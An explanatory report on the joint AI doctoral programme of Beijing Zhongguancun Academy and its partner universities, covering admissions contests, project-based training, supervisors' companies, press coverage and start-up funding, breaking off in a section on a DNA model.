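# The joint AI doctorate of Beijing Zhongguancun Academy and its partner universities

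## The academy, its partner universities and who is responsible for the student

Beijing Zhongguancun Academy (北京中关村学院) is a teaching and research body in Haidian, the university district in the north-west of Beijing. The academy and its 31 partner universities (共建高校), including Peking University and Tsinghua, jointly train doctoral students in artificial intelligence and in fields that use it, such as medicine, chemistry and materials science. Chinese universities call this a joint doctorate (联合培养), in which a university and an outside research body share the training of a doctoral student.

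China's Ministry of Education and the city of Beijing founded the academy in 2024. A preparatory group formed on 7 June of that year and the first students arrived 98 days later, on 13 September, according to 张 (2026), in *在这里，人才培养被重新定义*, a front-page report in China Education Daily. That is very little time for doctoral admissions. Peking University, 北京大学, issued the rules for its 2026 doctoral entrants in October 2025, most of a year ahead. The most likely explanation is that the academy did not have to admit anyone to a doctorate. State television reporters said in 首都教育's *新闻联播关注* (2026) that it selects all its students from the partner universities' doctoral students, so a university had presumably already admitted each of them.

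The academy has a sister body, the Zhongguancun Institute of Artificial Intelligence (中关村人工智能研究院). According to the China News Service report *（活力中国调研行）中关村两院“乘法效应”培育AI新人才* (杜, 李 and 贾, 2026), the academy handles teaching and training, while the institute develops technology and brings it to market. The two bodies write their joint name with a multiplication sign. Dong Bin, the academy's executive vice-president, told the reporters that the sign means each body amplifies the other. *北京中关村两院探索发展新范式* (2026), a report in Beijing Youth Daily (北京青年报), compares the two bodies to a shop with a factory behind it.

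In practice, little separates the academy from the institute. Chen Kai heads embodied intelligence (AI for robots and other machines that act in the physical world) at both, and Wang Yue heads energy science at both. None of the reporters names the institute's founders separately from the academy's.

### Why Beijing wanted a new body

We found no founding document from 2024 that explains why a city with so many universities needed another institution. The reasons on record date from two years later and come from the academy's leaders and from reporters.

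One reason is economic. The state television reporters asked how Beijing could turn its strengths in education, science and talent into an industrial advantage. The city has tried to do this partly by building research bodies outside the universities. By June 2026 it had ten of them in frontier fields, as well as 36 research consortia led by large technology companies.

The other reason is how universities teach. A conventional university sorts students into subjects, teaches those subjects and leaves application to the end. Zhang writes that the academy starts from a practical problem and has projects but no disciplines, so a chemist and a computer scientist work on the same project from the start. Liu Tieyan, the academy's president, hopes that if China one day produces large numbers of world-class AI researchers who stay in the country, a good share of them will have come from the academy.

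These reasons support a different kind of doctorate, but they don't quite show that it needed a new institution. Beijing has been changing its existing universities too. In March 2025, after the academy was founded, the city's Party committee set up a leading group for education, science and talent, and one of the group's 36 measures brings 48 scarce or forward-looking disciplines into Beijing's universities. Universities had also run joint doctorates with outside laboratories well before 2024. The academy is new more in its scale, as a single institution that works with 31 universities and takes about 330 students a year, while an ordinary agreement of this kind may cover a handful of places.

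### The partner universities

A search found no admissions rules from the academy, no notice from any of its partners and no official list of the 31 partners. The state television reporters name only one partner, Peking University. Elsewhere, reporters identify students by their home universities, which adds Nankai University in Tianjin, Xiamen University in the south-east, and Tsinghua, Beihang and Beijing Institute of Technology, all in Beijing.

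Sources differ on whether a student's home university is always a partner. State television says "all" students come from the 31, while 张 writes "mainly" (主要), which leaves room for a few from elsewhere. Someone at a university outside the six above should ask its graduate school whether it has an agreement with the academy, and ask to see it.

### How a joint doctorate divides the work

Without that text, the best guide to what an agreement has to settle is what other institutions have published. The fullest example is the 2025 admissions notice from Harbin Institute of Technology, 哈尔滨工业大学, for its programme with the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. Beijing's science commission set up that institute as a non-profit research body, so it is somewhat similar to the academy, but there is no evidence that the academy adopted the programme's terms.

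A Harbin student in this programme applies to the university, which holds the student's registration (学籍) and personnel file throughout. The student first takes courses, mainly at the university, and must earn all the credits and pass the university's assessments before moving on. The student then does research and thesis work mainly at the institute in Beijing, in principle for at least two years.

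The student has two supervisors, one on each side, an arrangement Chinese notices call dual supervision (双导师制). The thesis topic must fit the institute's own research plan, and both supervisors must approve it. Both also take part in the main stages of the thesis. Harbin alone sets the standard for the thesis, which must meet the university's requirements for a doctorate in the student's own discipline before the student can apply to defend it. The notice contains no procedure for resolving a deadlock between the supervisors.

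In the second, simpler example, University of Science and Technology Beijing (北京科技大学) offered one place for 2026 with Taihang Laboratory, a national laboratory for aircraft propulsion based in Chengdu. The two institutions draw up the training plan together. The student first takes courses in Beijing, usually for no more than a year, then works at the laboratory on one of its main research projects. Here too the student has two supervisors, although the notice includes only one name and no rule on who approves the topic.

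| | Harbin Institute of Technology and the Beijing Institute for General AI (2025) | University of Science and Technology Beijing and Taihang Laboratory (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Places | 6 | 1 |
| Normal length | 4 years; 5 straight from a bachelor's | 4 years |
| Who grants the degree | Harbin | University of Science and Technology Beijing |
| Tuition | Student pays Harbin | Student pays the university |
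| Stipend | Rules of both bodies; the institute adds an allowance and money for meals and commuting | Rules of both bodies; no further detail |
| Housing | University dormitory during courses; housing subsidy from the institute during research | A general promise of support at the laboratory |
| Afterwards | The institute may keep strong students on | Free choice on both sides; the laboratory hires the best |

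Two of the academy's partners have made similar arrangements before. A 2020 notice from Tsinghua University (清华大学) describes joint doctorates in biology with the Academy of Military Sciences. Students take courses at Tsinghua, do their research and write their thesis at the outside body, and receive a Tsinghua degree. A notice from Peking University (北京大学) describes its 2021 programme with Changping Laboratory, a life-science laboratory in Beijing, in which students are registered at the university and receive its degree.

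### What this leaves open at the academy

The evidence about the academy is best on where students are registered. Reporters describe Zhang Boya, a member of the academy's first cohort, as a doctoral student of the 2024 cohort at Nankai University's medical school, and Jia Zuolong as one of the 2025 cohort at Beijing Institute of Technology. This is how one describes a student registered at the university. Peking University's 2026 rules forbid its graduate students to hold two registrations at once, so a Peking University student at the academy cannot also be registered at the academy. The same is very likely true for the other partners, but no document confirms it.

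The institution where a student is registered probably awards the degree. None of the June 2026 reports mentions the academy awarding its own degree, and all four published arrangements also suggest that the registering institution does. Applicants may still want written confirmation, because this determines which institution's name is on the certificate.

Thesis requirements are harder to reconcile, because Harbin's students must meet the standard of a particular discipline, while the academy doesn't organise its work by discipline. Wu Qianyun came from physical chemistry at Xiamen University and joined a project that applies AI to solid-state batteries. Zhang Boya, from a medical school, works with five other doctoral students from several universities on a robotic system for breast surgery. If each university applies its usual rules, the six will have to write separate theses on one shared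 project and satisfy examiners in different fields. Peking University avoided part of this difficulty in the Changping programme by registering the students in its own interdisciplinary academy, under a subject called integrated life sciences. It is unknown whether any partner has done something similar for Zhongguancun Academy's students, and a university thinking of joining would do well to settle this first.

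Reporters establish only that the academy funds research projects that students propose themselves, according to state television's report in 首都教育's *北京：教学围着项目转 推进教育科技人才一体发展* (2026). No document shows who pays the stipend or whether the academy adds to it. Tuition probably goes to the home university, as in both agreements above. Peking University's 2026 tuition for a full-time academic doctorate is 10,000 yuan a year, or 40,000 to 50,000 yuan over the normal length of the program.

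Students work in Haidian, where the academy occupies one section of a technology park and has laboratories in its own research building. It is also unclear where they live, which matters more to a student from Xiamen than to one from Tsinghua. At Peking University, for example, eligibility for a room depends on the type of place a student holds. Full-time students on academic degrees may apply if their personnel file is at the university, and they pay for the room themselves. Students on professional degrees, or on places funded by research grants, do not get a room. Eligibility ends after the normal length of the degree, so a student whose project overruns would have to find other housing.

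The academy has supervisors of its own, and the surgical robot team works under a group of them from several disciplines. The state television item mentions joint guidance by a university supervisor and a company supervisor, but as a measure across Beijing, not as a rule of the academy. No document shows whether every student keeps a supervisor at the home university, or what that supervisor may approve or refuse.

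Chen Kai supervises students at the academy and has also founded a company, and nearly half of the company's technical staff are his students, 首都教育 reported. His interest in the company's product can conflict with their interest in finishing a thesis, though he may well be an excellent supervisor. A second supervisor with a real veto, as at Harbin, would be the obvious protection for the students.

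### How long it takes

Peking University's rules for 2026 entrants set the normal length of a doctorate at four years for students with a master's degree and five for those who come straight from a bachelor's. The rules require at least five years in total for students who move from a master's programme into a doctorate without a break. Particular programmes may differ, but Harbin also uses four and five years, which suggests that these lengths are typical.

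By that measure, members of the 2024 cohort who began their doctorates that September would normally finish in 2028 if they had a master's and in 2029 if not. Zhang Boya's university cohort and academy cohort are both 2024, so she began her doctorate when the academy opened. Any classmates who were already partway through a doctorate could finish sooner. The first theses from the others are still about two years away.

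## How students are chosen, and how many

The academy's leaders say they want to choose doctoral students for their potential, rather than for the degrees, exam marks, papers and references that universities usually go by. Dong Bin told Zhang that they look for people who can find new problems in uncertain conditions and offer solutions. Candidates therefore take coding and mathematics tests, sit an interview, and then spend two days in contests that run from 8 a.m. to 8 p.m. each day.

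### Who can apply, and when

Applicants always or almost always need a doctoral place at one of the 31 partner universities, depending on whether "all" or "mainly" is correct. They probably also need to be starting their doctorate, since Jia Zuolong and Zhang Boya both seem to have joined the academy in the year they began at their universities. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, but the academy may not consider second-year students.

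For the first cohort, the university almost certainly decided first, because the academy had little time. In June 2024 the academy's site was empty buildings, and its staff selected more than 300 doctoral students within three months, according to *Education Adapts to Technology, Talent Follows Industry Trends*, a February 2026 article by Deep News.

The order is less certain for later cohorts. The state television report that 首都教育 posted suggests that the university still goes first. But 张 mentions that school pupils at the academy's youth camp in the winter holiday of 2026 watched teams of doctoral students pitch at a hackathon. If that was the selection contest for the 2026 cohort, it took place before many universities had settled their lists. It could equally have been an event for students already at the academy.

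This matters to applicants because someone who already has a university place when the academy turns them down can presumably carry on with an ordinary doctorate, while someone applying for a place reserved for the joint programme, like the six at Harbin, might be left without a doctoral place. None of the reports gives a timetable, so applicants would need to ask the home university's graduate school.

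Deep News also mentions special admissions for "eccentric talents" but doesn't explain what they are. They may be a separate route that lets applicants skip some of the tests, or just another name for the ordinary route.

### The tests and the interview

Very little is public about the first stages. 张 says the second test is on 数理, a term that can cover physics as well as mathematics. She gives no syllabus, sample question or pass mark, and it isn't clear whether a candidate who fails a test still goes on to the contests.

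The tests presumably set a minimum, since a chemist who joins a project with computer scientists needs enough programming and mathematics to follow their work. Any such test favours people from computing, which fits poorly with the search for potential, but a low pass mark would solve most of the problem.

It would also help to know whether candidates may use AI in the coding test. *这届大学生，狂卷黑客松* (雷, 陈, 王 and colleagues, 2026), an article on the technology site Huxiu, describes students of journalism and foreign languages who now build working products with AI coding tools. A test without those tools measures how well students write code themselves, which they do less and less. There is still a reasonable case for such a test, since people who can't read code will struggle to notice an AI system's mistakes.

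No reporter describes the interview. 张 groups it with the two contests as one "comprehensive" assessment (综合素质考核), separate from the tests, but does not say how much each part counts.

### A day on a problem from industry

The academy calls the first contest the AI实战赛, roughly "AI in practice". Candidates get a real company problem with no standard answer. They may use any online tool, and the academy gives them access to computing clusters, which are large groups of linked machines. Examiners judge the answer and watch each candidate all day to see how they start from nothing and what they do at each step.

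This twelve-hour test is closer to research than an ordinary exam is, because doctoral students rarely get well-posed questions and can use the internet. Over the twelve hours, an examiner can see whether a candidate checks a surprising result or abandons an approach that isn't working, which a list of publications doesn't show.

The weakness is that so much depends on the examiner. One examiner may interpret a long pause as careful thought, while another may decide that the candidate is stuck. The academy could reduce this risk by using written criteria and two examiners for each candidate. It may already do so, but the reports contain no information about either measure.

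Candidates also arrive with unequal experience, even though the clusters give them all the same free computing power on the day. A student whose laboratory has paid for the best AI models for a year will know how to divide a task among them and which of their answers to distrust, while a student from a hospital department may be using a cluster for the first time. Examiners could easily mistake that experience for potential. A few weeks of free access for all candidates before the contest would help.

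The selection also tests stamina. 杜 and colleagues report that the academy wants candidates to work under real pressure, and twelve-hour days do create it. But a doctorate takes four or five years, and some good researchers work slowly. Two days of this length are also harder for anyone with a health condition or a small child, and no reporter mentions adjustments for them.

### The hackathon

The academy's hackathon (黑客松), a contest in which teams build a working prototype against a deadline, lasts 12 hours instead of the usual 24 to 72. The evening before, candidates take a two-hour crash course in starting a company. In the morning they form teams of eight to ten, and by evening each team must choose an idea, design a product with the help of AI, write a business plan, produce publicity material and pitch the result. Observers follow every team member, and several dozen judges from industry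 and venture capital score the pitches with sticky notes.

State television mentions only this contest, and describes it as a way to find students with the hands-on ability to solve real problems. A team contest can also show what a day of solo work can't, such as who listens, who takes on the dull jobs, and whether a chemist and a programmer can understand each other. The academy has good reason to look for these qualities because it puts students from different fields on the same projects.

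The idea has some support from an organiser of a similar event. For *黑客松赛事为何火爆*, a report in China Youth Daily, 陈 (2026) interviewed Wang Mingyue, whose organisation held a 48-hour robotics hackathon in Haidian that July for more than 200 young developers. Wang tells investors to lower their expectations of the products, few of which will ever reach a market, but she said they can find promising people in 48 hours. She has an interest in saying so, but her view fits the academy's decision to watch the candidates as well as score the product.

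Wang added that hers was not a business-plan contest. The academy's partly is, and its teams have a quarter of the time, so presentation is likely to count for more. A judge with five minutes and a sticky note will mostly be judging the pitch. The number of teams adds to this, since the 330 or so students who eventually get in would by themselves make 33 to 41 teams. Their five-minute pitches would take about three hours in total, unless the academy splits the candidates into several sessions.

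Winning a hackathon is not very good evidence that a solution is good. Lei and colleagues describe a team of first-year students at Shanghai Jiao Tong University who won one with a system for looking up washing machines. One of them, Ryan, later concluded that their design had only worked around the problem of connecting the machines to the internet.

Practice seems to help some people do better at hackathons. A journalism student at Nanjing University won nothing at her first, then began studying the set topics in advance and took two first prizes within half a year. Chen met a business graduate with 18 awards. But a computer science student in the Huxiu article entered five contests in three months and won only a minor prize. So hackathon skill is partly separate from computing skill. China had nearly 500 hackathons in the first half of 2026, so a determined applicant has plenty of chances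 to practice.

The reporters disagree about how the teams form. 张 writes that candidates group themselves freely (自由组队). 杜 and colleagues, whose report appeared a day later and draws on Dong Bin, write that they team up at random (随机组队). If candidates choose, several from one Beijing laboratory can form a team before they arrive, while someone who comes alone from Xiamen has to win over strangers. If teams are random, everyone has to work with strangers, and a strong candidate may land in a weak group. The reporters don't explain whether the team's score counts for each member, which would affect how much a weak group hurts a strong candidate. The two accounts may describe different years, or "random" may only mean that nobody arranges the teams beforehand, so applicants would do well to prepare for both methods.

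The venture capitalists who judge the contest are good at spotting something that people will pay for. The contest suits candidates like Jia Zuolong, who told 张 that he came to start a company. A student who wants to understand why a training method works has little to offer these judges. The academy also counts very basic research among its aims, and if it wants theorists as well, it has to find them in the tests and the interview.

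### Zhang Boya and the first cohort

Zhang Boya, a Nankai medical student, is the academy's best-known example of someone ordinary selection might have missed. She had not worked deeply on AI and knew little about mechanical engineering. 张 suggests that an "AI school" that chose students in the traditional way would probably never have noticed her.

The present process could favour someone like her. Her place at Nankai made her eligible. The coding and mathematics tests would have been the hardest part for her. In the first contest, examiners could have credited her for learning quickly, and in the second, a team with an idea for a medical product would have welcomed someone who knew medicine.

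But nobody has reported her scores, what she did in either contest, or even whether she took part in both. 张 writes that she came in through a practical assessment that is "steadily improving" (日益完善), which implies it has changed since 2024. In that first hurried summer, the staff seem more likely to have run a simpler version than two day-long contests with clusters and dozens of judges. AI coding tools were also much weaker then, so a medical student had less help with the programming than a candidate has now.

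She may also have been admitted because a new institution with more than 300 places to fill in one summer was not very hard to get into. The number of applicants would help to settle this, but it is not in any of the reports, for 2024 or for later years. Her later work on a surgical robotics project shows that the academy had a use for her, but not that it chose her because of the contests. A better test would be to compare admitted students with rejected applicants, many of whom are presumably doing doctorates at the same universities.

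### Numbers and fields

| When | Students | Source |
|---|---|---|
| First cohort, September 2024 | More than 300 | Deep News |
| Each cohort, as of June 2026 | About 330 | 张 |
| Total in June 2026 | More than 600 | 杜 and colleagues |
| 2026 cohort, as planned in June 2026 | About 330 more | 杜 and colleagues |

The figures are consistent. A first cohort of just over 300 and a second of about 330 add up to about 630 or slightly more, so not many students can have left by June 2026, although the figures are too rounded to rule out a few dozen departures. If the 2026 cohort arrived as planned, the total is now above 900. There appears to be no published count of the students who arrived in autumn 2026, and no exact figure for 2024.

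An intake of 330 averages between ten and eleven students a year for each partner university. The distribution may be very uneven, and a university considering joining would want to know if it gets a fixed quota or if its students compete with those from other universities for places.

张 reports that each cohort covers more than 50 fields, from computing and materials to medicine, and that about 20% of the students come from interdisciplinary subjects that involve AI (AI交叉学科). That is about 66 people a year. 张 does not break down the other 80%, so most of the cohort could be computer scientists, with one or two students in each of the remaining fields. Zhang Boya and the chemist Wu Qianyun probably belong to that 80% too, but the figures do not show how many others like them get in each year, which is what an applicant from outside computing most needs to know.

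## Training through projects, short courses and companies

New students at the academy join a research project on their first day and then work out what they need to study. Chen Kai told state television that students who start this way go looking for the knowledge they lack. The academy calls this project-based training (项目制), whereas at Harbin courses come first.

No reporter describes a student's full week. The project seems to take up most of it, with short courses fitted around it, and some students also work at a company. It is unclear how much time students spend on work for their home university. If a partner requires its own courses and credits, as Harbin does, the first year is much fuller than Chen's account suggests. If Xiamen has such a requirement, its students would have to earn those credits while far from their home campus. Applicants may want to ask their graduate school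 which of the academy's courses count towards the degree.

### The four kinds of project

Qin Tao, a vice-president of the academy, told Zhang that it has four kinds of project: national strategic tasks, projects led by supervisors, projects that students start themselves (自主立项), and a "future laboratory" (未来实验室) for unconventional ideas.

In a national task, the research question comes from the state's priorities. China Youth Daily reported in September 2026 that Liu Tieyan wants students to work on "chokepoint" problems (卡脖子), meaning technologies for which China depends on foreign suppliers. Many of the national tasks are probably of this type. Supervisor-led projects are the closest to an ordinary doctorate, because an established researcher chooses the topic and students join. Zhang gives no example of the future laboratory's work and doesn't explain who decides whether an idea is unconventional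 enough for it.

Students who want to run their own project have to defend it before a review panel and persuade the panel that the question is worth answering. The academy helps them prepare the proposal. If the panel approves the project, the academy provides funding, assigns them a mentor from industry and holds regular progress meetings, according to 首都教育.

This is an unusual amount of freedom, since doctoral students more often work on whatever their supervisor has a grant for. It is hard to tell how many students can get it. No reporter mentions the typical budget, who sits on the panel or how many proposals it has turned down, so the eleven approvals could be most of the proposals or a small share of them.

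Zhang Boya's surgical robot is the best documented of these projects. The six students met at the academy and proposed it together. In minimally invasive breast surgery, the surgeon works through a small opening and can't see the tissue directly. The students are building an imaging system that shows the tissue in three dimensions in real time, and a robotic arm that could later carry a small cutting device. Beijing Youth Daily reports technical breakthroughs on the robot and on virtual simulation, but gives no measurements, such as the arm's accuracy, and mentions no tests on patients. A surgical device normally needs years of trials, so the students will probably finish their doctorates before any hospital uses the robot.

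At the academy, the team's members met in the same building and could apply for their own budget. A large university with medical and engineering schools could assemble a similar team, but its members would sit in different departments and depend on supervisors with separate grants.

### Students, staff and projects in numbers

In June 2026 the academy had about 600 students, 200 teachers and researchers, and 120 projects, an average of five students and 1.7 staff per project. Students had initiated 11 of the projects. If each of those had six members, like the surgical team, they would involve 66 people, or 11% of the students, so most students probably work on a question that somebody else chose.

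These averages are rough because 杜 and colleagues attribute the projects to the academy and the institute together, so some projects may have no students. Some students also work on more than one project, and the 200 staff include researchers who may not supervise anyone.

Nearly 300 new students attended an opening lecture at the academy on 7 September 2026, according to China Youth Daily. That is fewer than the planned 330, although a few may have missed the lecture. If nobody had left and the staff had not grown, the academy would now have about 4.5 students per staff member.

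### Short courses and free choice

The academy's courses on new research last eight class hours, spread over four weeks. A class hour in China is usually 45 minutes, so a course takes about six hours. The material comes from the previous three to six months of research, and a teacher who gives the course a second time has to replace at least half of the material.

Teachers who replace just half of their material can follow both rules only if they repeat their courses soon. After a year, all the original material would be more than six months old, so keeping half of it would break the first rule. The academy may repeat courses every few months, or it may treat the first rule as an aim rather than a requirement.

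Short courses suit AI, where a method can go from a first paper to wide use in less time than a university takes to approve a new course. But teachers have to rewrite a lot of material, and other researchers have had little time to check the newest results, so some of what students learn will turn out to be wrong. Six hours is enough for students to learn that a method exists and roughly how it works, but they have to get practice from their projects.

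Students choose their own courses instead of following a fixed programme. Dong Bin compared this to ordering from a menu (点餐式选课). A chemist on a battery project could take a course on AI models of molecules and skip one on robot control.

### How students learn the foundations

The risk is that students learn only what their project needs. A student who has to get an image model working quickly will learn how to run it, but may never learn the statistics needed to judge when to distrust it. It is also hard for students to choose a course on a subject they don't know they need.

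The academy's answer is partly that it offers more than short courses. It also stresses basic theory and classic courses, according to 杜 and colleagues. Its leaders sum up their approach as "six extremes" (六极), which include "extremely basic" and "extremely classic" alongside "extremely applied" and "extremely frontier". This is still mostly a slogan, and no reporter names a classic course or mentions whether any is compulsory.

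The qualifying exam is better evidence. Jia Zuolong told 张 in November 2026 that the academy gives doctoral students a closed-book exam in mathematics and the basics of AI, which he considers stricter than the exams at many universities. Some of his classmates find it stressful. A demanding exam would fix much of the problem with free choice, because students who had avoided mathematics would fail. How demanding it is depends on the pass mark and on what happens to those who fail, and neither is public. Jia approves of the exam, but a medical student may feel differently. Jia has two degrees in physics and says the move into AI was not hard for him because both fields rest on mathematics.

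The exam apparently doesn't cover the foundations of any other field. For those, the academy seems to rely on what students learned at their universities. Wu Qianyun's case shows how much that knowledge can matter. When she joined the project on solid-state batteries, in which ions move through a solid instead of a liquid, she and her teammates from computer science often couldn't understand each other in meetings. Then the teammates produced predictions that looked promising. Wu knew how ions move through materials, and she suggested checking the trend against the physical process first. The team rechecked the data and the model and found that fluctuations in the data had strongly affected some of the results. 张 writes that the whole project would have gone off course if they had carried on as planned.

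This is a good argument for putting people from different fields on one project, because a team of computer scientists alone might have spent months on a false lead. But it is a single case, and 张 gives no figures for the error. The case is a weaker argument for teaching through projects, because Wu came to the team as a physical chemist from a conventional university. If every university trained students as the academy does, the next battery team might have nobody who could raise a similar objection.

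### AI safety

The reporters name no course or project on AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm or acting against their developers' intentions. But they name fewer than a dozen of the roughly 120 projects, and even fewer courses, so the academy may well do some safety work.

Some of the named projects would certainly benefit from safety work. In June 2026 the academy and the institute showed visiting reporters a "self-evolving" large model (自进化大模型). A model that changes itself is harder to test for safety, because the version people use may differ from the version that passed the tests. They also showed Carbon, a model that generates DNA sequences. Its team announced that Carbon would be open source, which makes misuse harder to prevent. No reporter mentions what checks either team made. A student who wanted to work on such checks could propose a project,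 but would have to convince the panel that preventing harm is valuable.

### Teachers, mentors and a start-up community

About 30% of the academy's teachers come from industry, or about 60 people if that share applies to all 200 teachers and researchers. They include a former partner at Microsoft and a former chief scientist of Meituan, a Chinese delivery company. Guest teachers also come from companies. Gao Jing, a doctoral student, told state television that these guests are co-founders or chief scientists who talk about problems from their own work, which students at ordinary universities seldom hear about.

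Liu wants to turn problems like these into topics for training. The speakers at the opening lecture in September were the head of China Mobile's research institute, the founder of a robotics company and the chief designer of a rocket. The lecture is weak evidence of the academy's own links with industry, because the city organised it as the first in a series, with others planned at Peking University and Tsinghua.

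The industry mentor on a student-initiated project is presumably involved more continuously than a guest teacher. A good mentor could tell the surgical team early that hospitals won't buy a certain design. It is unclear whether mentors have any say over a thesis or may invest in the projects they advise.

Students who want to start a company can walk to the Zhongguancun AI Beiwei Community (中关村AI北纬社区) in a few minutes. It houses more than 100 AI start-up projects, many of them from the academy, and offers small teams funding and discounts on computing power and AI models. Chen describes students who run into a problem at a company in the morning and discuss it with teachers and classmates in the afternoon.

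Jia has used more of this support than any other student in the press reports. The academy selected him after a camp in March 2025, where teachers watched candidates play games to see how they led and cooperated. He arrived that September and a month later joined an incubation scheme called the Million Plan (百万计划), which is meant to help students earn their first million yuan. It took ten students in its first round. There he met his three co-founders, who come from Westlake, Tianjin and Xiamen universities. Two handle the technology, the third knows law, and Jia is responsible for the product and the market.

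The academy introduced the four to leading law firms in Beijing, where they saw how lawyers spend their days and which steps take the longest. They decided to build an AI assistant that could do the basic work of a trainee lawyer. In February 2026, five months after Jia's arrival, they registered the company. The academy provided office space, early development resources and legal advice. The product came out in July, and Jia says it had more than 1,000 active users in a little over two months. One of his partners spent the summer at a law firm in Xi'an, writing code alongside the lawyers who would use the product.

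Jia does all this alongside two research projects. One continues his work at Beijing Institute of Technology on AI and physics, and the other is on generative models, with a full-time supervisor at the academy. He told 张 that he has never worried about graduating, because a business needs patents, and papers will follow as a by-product. That seems optimistic, since work on a legal assistant is unlikely to produce a physics thesis. His physics research looks like the surest way to a degree, but the company currently takes more of his energy. If his university allows the usual four years, he has until 2029 to finish his doctorate.

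### Working in a supervisor's company

Jia chose this risk himself, and as a founder he gains if the company succeeds. Students who work for their supervisor's company have less control.

The academy allows its staff to found companies part-time. Chen's company, 深度机智, develops AI for robots. When he started out, he worried most about money, people and computing power, according to Beijing Youth Daily. His students have since partly met the need for people, and they make up nearly half of the company's technical staff. That would be only about four students if the company still has the roughly ten people the newspaper reported.

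Working with the company gives students access to robots, which are expensive and need engineers to keep them running. One of the company's robots is learning to pick up test tubes and dispense precise amounts of liquid, so students can test their methods on a task that a laboratory might pay for. Some students may also get jobs at the company.

An engineer who disagrees with Chen can resign, but a student who resigns may also lose a supervisor. Students also find it difficult to refuse a request from someone who will judge their research, though no reporter mentions a complaint from any of Chen's students.

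Their interests can diverge over the thesis topic, because the company needs a robot that works reliably and examiners look for something new. Six months spent making a robot drop fewer test tubes could help customers a lot but add very little to a thesis. The press reports contain no rule on who approves a topic at the academy, or on whether a supervisor may assign one that serves his own company.

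Publication can cause similar problems. Companies often keep a method secret or patent it first, and publishing too early can make a patent impossible. A delay of a few months does little harm, but keeping the method secret could leave the student without a thesis chapter. Jia was pleased to hear at the selection camp that the academy does not judge students by papers alone, but this only helps if the home university agrees. No reporter mentions a limit on how long a company can hold back a student's results.

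Pay is just as unclear. State television describes work at Chen's company as both product development and teaching. Students don't expect a salary for being taught, so a company could easily have them do an engineer's work without pay. Chen's company may pay them properly, but the reports don't mention wages.

Press reports mention a rule for only one of these matters, ownership. According to Beijing Youth Daily, the academy's education foundation has a company called the Garage Platform (车库平台), and the academy wants everyone to agree on the income from intellectual property and any donated shares when a new company is founded. Founders presumably give these shares to the foundation in return for support. Agreeing early makes sense because the shares are worth little then, so there is less to dispute.

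But this mostly protects the people there at the start. A student who joins a year later and invents a better gripper had no part in the agreement. Chinese patent law generally gives an employer the rights to inventions that people make as part of their job or mainly with the employer's resources. This student might have used equipment from the company, the academy and the home university, so all three could have a claim.

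The academy may well have internal rules on topics, publication and pay that the reporters didn't ask about. Students would be wise to get any such rules in writing before they start work at a supervisor's company.

Wang Yue, who applies AI to fusion energy, is chief technology officer of his company, and someone he met through the academy and the institute is chief executive. A student who worked there could therefore at least take a question about pay or hours to someone other than their supervisor.

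## What the results and the Chinese press coverage show

The main Chinese reports of June 2026 are all favourable, and all come from outlets that belong to the state or the Communist Party. Two are close to the academy's founders. The Ministry of Education runs China Education Daily, and Beijing Youth Daily belongs to the city's branch of the Communist Youth League. The reporters may well have their facts right, but they had little reason to look for students who regretted joining the programme.

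### What the reporters argue

One argument in the coverage is that universities change too slowly for AI. Deep News made this argument most fully in February 2026, saying that a university must rearrange departments, staff and money to change a degree programme, while the technology changes every month. Zhang Yaotian, deputy director of Beijing's education commission, agreed that universities have to reform.

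The same article contains some evidence against this. By September 2025 Beijing had added 220 programmes in AI, quantum technology and other fields it urgently needed, so its universities can create new degrees fairly quickly. It is harder to know whether they also update the teaching in existing degrees, and a new programme can easily consist of old courses. But a university could copy just the academy's short courses.

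The other argument is that the ability to pose a good problem matters more than a list of papers. This also guides how the academy selects students. 张 argued this in China Education Daily on 11 June. One of her examples is Li Qiuyi, a staff researcher who joined the academy because it judges research by whether it has a real effect, not by how many papers it produces.

This is a reasonable complaint about universities, because counting papers rewards publishing many small, safe results. But outsiders can check a paper, whereas the academy's own leaders presumably decide what counts as a real effect.

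Li's career also shows that judging by impact can be unfair. At a large technology company, Li built an AI model of DNA and published a paper on it. A few days later an American team released a similar model, Evo 2, which got nearly all the attention. Li's paper was probably *GENERator* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025), which lists Li's affiliations as Alibaba Cloud, the academy and the institute. Li told 张 that the technology was good enough but lacked patient support and industrial-scale resources. A university that looked only at impact might have given Li no credit for this work, though one that counted papers would have.

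### Several reports from one visit

On 12 June 2026 the academy hosted journalists on a press tour called 活力中国调研行, roughly "Vibrant China". 杜 and colleagues published their report for China News Service that evening, and state television posted its own on 14 June. Beijing Youth Daily's 15 June report doesn't mention the tour, but it covers the same surgical robot and attributes its figures to Dong Bin, who also spoke to the visiting reporters.

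The agreement between these reports is therefore weak evidence that they are accurate. The several newspapers that report about 120 projects are most likely repeating one figure from the academy. China Education Daily published the day before the tour, so 张 must have reported separately, but she also relied on the academy's leaders, staff and students, and the academy supplied the photograph.

People's Daily followed on 23 September 2026 with a feature whose headline is about planting "seeds" of daring in young students. The academy supplied the photographs for this feature too, including ones of the hackathon and of a student pitching a project.

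None of the four June reports quotes a supervisor at a partner university, a rejected applicant or a student who left. These are the people most likely to know about the programme's problems. We could not search for independent criticism or for students' own posts, so there may be plenty of both. Applicants would probably learn more from talking to two or three current students for an hour than from all of the press coverage.

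### Start-up funding

The reporters present investment as one of the main signs of success. In January 2026, Deep News reported that start-ups at the academy and the institute had raised nearly 200 million yuan. By June the total was over 300 million yuan, a little more than 40 million US dollars, according to Beijing Youth Daily. Both outlets reported more than 100 projects in incubation.

The June total of "over 300 million" yuan is odd, because the newspaper also reports that Chen Kai's robotics company has raised 300 million in three rounds and Wang Yue's fusion company has raised 100 million. These two companies, both led by academy staff, account for about 400 million. The June total is still literally true, but it may be out of date, or it may leave out money that the companies raised without the academy's help.

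In either case, students' companies seem to have received very little of the money. Even if the true total was 500 million yuan, the two staff companies would account for 80% of it, leaving the other hundred or so projects with about a million yuan each on average. The increase since January could have come entirely from one funding round at Chen's company. No reporter mentions how much Jia Zuolong's company, the best-known one founded by students, has raised.

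It would also help to know who the investors are. 张 mentions that the academy has its own venture fund, and money from that fund is weaker evidence of quality than money from an investor with no connection to the academy. Robotics and fusion attract a lot of investment anyway, so Chen and Wang might have raised similar sums elsewhere.

Chen's company released PhysBrain 1.0, a general-purpose AI model for robots, at the 2026 Zhongguancun Forum. Some of the students who work there probably worked on it, but Beijing Youth Daily doesn't describe what any student did and gives no test results for the model.

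### Carbon

Carbon, the DNA model that the academy showed to visiting reporters, is the result with the most public evidence. It generates DNA piece by piece, much as a chatbot generates text. It can also help identify harmful mutations, because a mutation is more likely to be harmful if the model assigns the mutated sequence a much lower probability than the normal one.

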